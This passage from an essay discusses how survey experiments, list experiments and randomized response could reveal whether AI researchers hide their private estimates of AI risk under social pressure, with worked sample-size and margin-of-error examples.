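Before the main experiment, Braghieri asked other students which side of each issue was more acceptable on campus, so he could predict which way public answers would shift on every statement. He also included five statements on which students would feel little pressure, such as ones about import tariffs and school uniforms. Public and private answers to these did not differ significantly. A difference might have meant that the promise of anonymity was changing how carefully people answered instead of how honestly.

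He also recorded students' behaviour, which let him check how well public and private answers matched it. Before the coin toss, students chose how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a women's organisation. About two weeks after the survey, they could anonymously sign a petition for training on sexual harassment.

The shift of 0.24 standard deviations towards the acceptable side came from the first wave, with 320 students, and amounted to about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Over all three waves, with 1,699 students at two campuses, Braghieri found a smaller shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, even though the screen in the last wave showed students in the public group their own first and last names.

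By the usual formula, a study needs about 1,900 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and about 550 for an effect of 0.24. The AI Impacts survey was large enough to detect either effect, but the surveys of the safety community were far too small. A study of that community would have to recruit much more widely, or rely on the pressure being much stronger than it was among these students.

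The same design would work in both communities. Researchers would first ask what estimate is acceptable to voice in each, then randomly promise anonymity to half of the participants and tell the others that colleagues might see their names. Placebo questions could cover technical forecasts that nobody minds getting wrong. Random assignment should come after people agree to take part, and the study should count those who drop out once they learn that their names may appear, because they may have the most to hide.

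A gap between public and private answers would show that being identifiable matters, but not why. Policy workers who soften their warnings to win over a senator would also answer differently in public and in private. An experiment in a dissertation by Fiorin suggests a way to narrow down the cause. Participants could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation, and fewer accepted when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. The difference disappeared among people who had come to think that Donald Trump was more popular. If conformity causes the gap among AI researchers, telling them that many of their colleagues privately share their view should shrink it.

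### Questions that protect each answer

Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if they work for a company with a few thousand employees and a strong legal department. Survey researchers can hide each person's answer even from themselves, using aggregation in list experiments and randomization in randomized response (Imai 2017, *Sensitive Survey Questions*).

Bursztyn and colleagues ran a list experiment in Saudi Arabia. They asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, and compared the answers for lists with and without a sensitive statement. Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers each get one of two such lists at random, and the sensitive statement is "I think AI is at least 10 per cent likely to cause human extinction". If researchers agree with 1.90 statements on average on the shorter list and 2.25 on the longer one, the added statement accounts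 for the extra 0.35, so about 35 per cent of them hold that view. If only 20 per cent say so under their own names, about 15 per cent are hiding it.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate of 35 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With 60 participants, the margin would be about 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. The other statements on the list must also be chosen carefully, because a participant who reports that every statement on the longer list is true reveals her answer.

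In randomized response, the participant rolls a die that only she can see. She answers "yes" if she rolls a one, "no" if she rolls a six, and truthfully otherwise. If p is the share of people for whom the true answer is yes, the share who say "yes" is 1/6 + (2/3)p. When 40 per cent say "yes", p is (0.4 − 0.167)/0.667, or 35 per cent. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the person or the die. With 1,000 participants the margin of error is under 5 points, much smaller than for the list, but people have to follow odd instructions even when that means giving a false answer.

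PoliSciData summarises a study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro that checked indirect methods of questioning against an official election result. These methods came closer to the result than direct questions did, and randomized response was one of the two least biased.

Hidden opinions may be less common than people suspect. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that misreporting typically shifted the results by less than 10 percentage points. The shift was close to zero in some areas, including racial prejudice, where many researchers had expected a large one. It was about 14 points for questions about support for authoritarian governments, which researchers expected people to exaggerate. When the bias is small, a direct question can be the better choice because it is much more precise.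 According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate overall only when the bias exceeds 5.6 points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 people.

Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only if four conditions hold. They must have somebody in mind whose reaction matters, think that this person could learn their answer, believe they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. The third condition, knowing the preferred answer, may often fail for AI risk. If a company's chief executive speaks of a 25 per cent chance of disaster while its press office stresses its safeguards, an employee may not know which answer would please her employer.

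### Beliefs about colleagues, and changes of job

Surveys can also ask people what they think their colleagues believe, as AE Studio did with alignment researchers. Wrong guesses show pluralistic ignorance, which has causes other than pressure, so the guesses are most useful when combined with a promise of anonymity to a random subset of respondents. Under conformity pressure, each person's public answer should move towards what she thinks the norm is. Suppose two researchers both privately put the risk at 15 per cent, but one thinks her colleagues say 5 per cent and the other thinks they say 40. The first should lower her figure in public and the second should raise hers. Other causes of agreement, such as shared evidence, strong priors and selection, give no reason to expect this pattern.

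Someone who has worked in a group for years may sincerely hold a view that she first adopted to fit in, so researchers using an anonymous survey would find no gap between her public and private views. A study that followed people who change jobs, recording their public and private estimates before and after the move, could separate several causes of agreement by their timing. If someone moves from a machine learning department to a safety group because she has become worried, her private estimate should rise before she leaves. If her new colleagues persuade her, both estimates should rise gradually after she arrives. If she is adjusting to a new norm, only her public estimate should jump.

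People choose their moves, so these comparisons are less reliable than ones based on random assignment. The most informative cases would be people who moved for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as a layoff or a partner's new job.

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI researchers, or an experiment that randomly assigned them to give risk estimates anonymously or under their own names. Chupilkin (2026) ran a list experiment on beliefs about AI in *Hidden Topics*, but the participants were language models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

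### Why suspicion has no direction

Without such studies, learning that people were under pressure to agree only cancels the evidence from their agreement, and gives no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a reader would put a risk at 10 per cent before hearing any expert's opinion. She hears that all the researchers at a company call it low, and lowers her estimate to 2 per cent. She then discovers that they would have suffered for calling it high, and would all have called it low whatever they believed. Their statements gave her no evidence, so she should return to 10 per cent, but no higher. Similarly, in Morris's *Political Correctness*, an adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information, so the listener's belief doesn't change.

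Learning what the researchers privately think would give her evidence, but private opinions can be wrong too. Suppose the company's researchers say 3 per cent in public and 8 per cent in private. If a perfect assessment of the evidence would give 1 per cent, pressure has brought their public figure closer to the right one. Similarly, a safety group that says 30 per cent in public and 20 per cent in private would be closer in public if the right figure were 40 per cent. Even a perfect measurement of the pressure on both groups would not show which group is nearer the right figure, because that depends on the evidence about AI.
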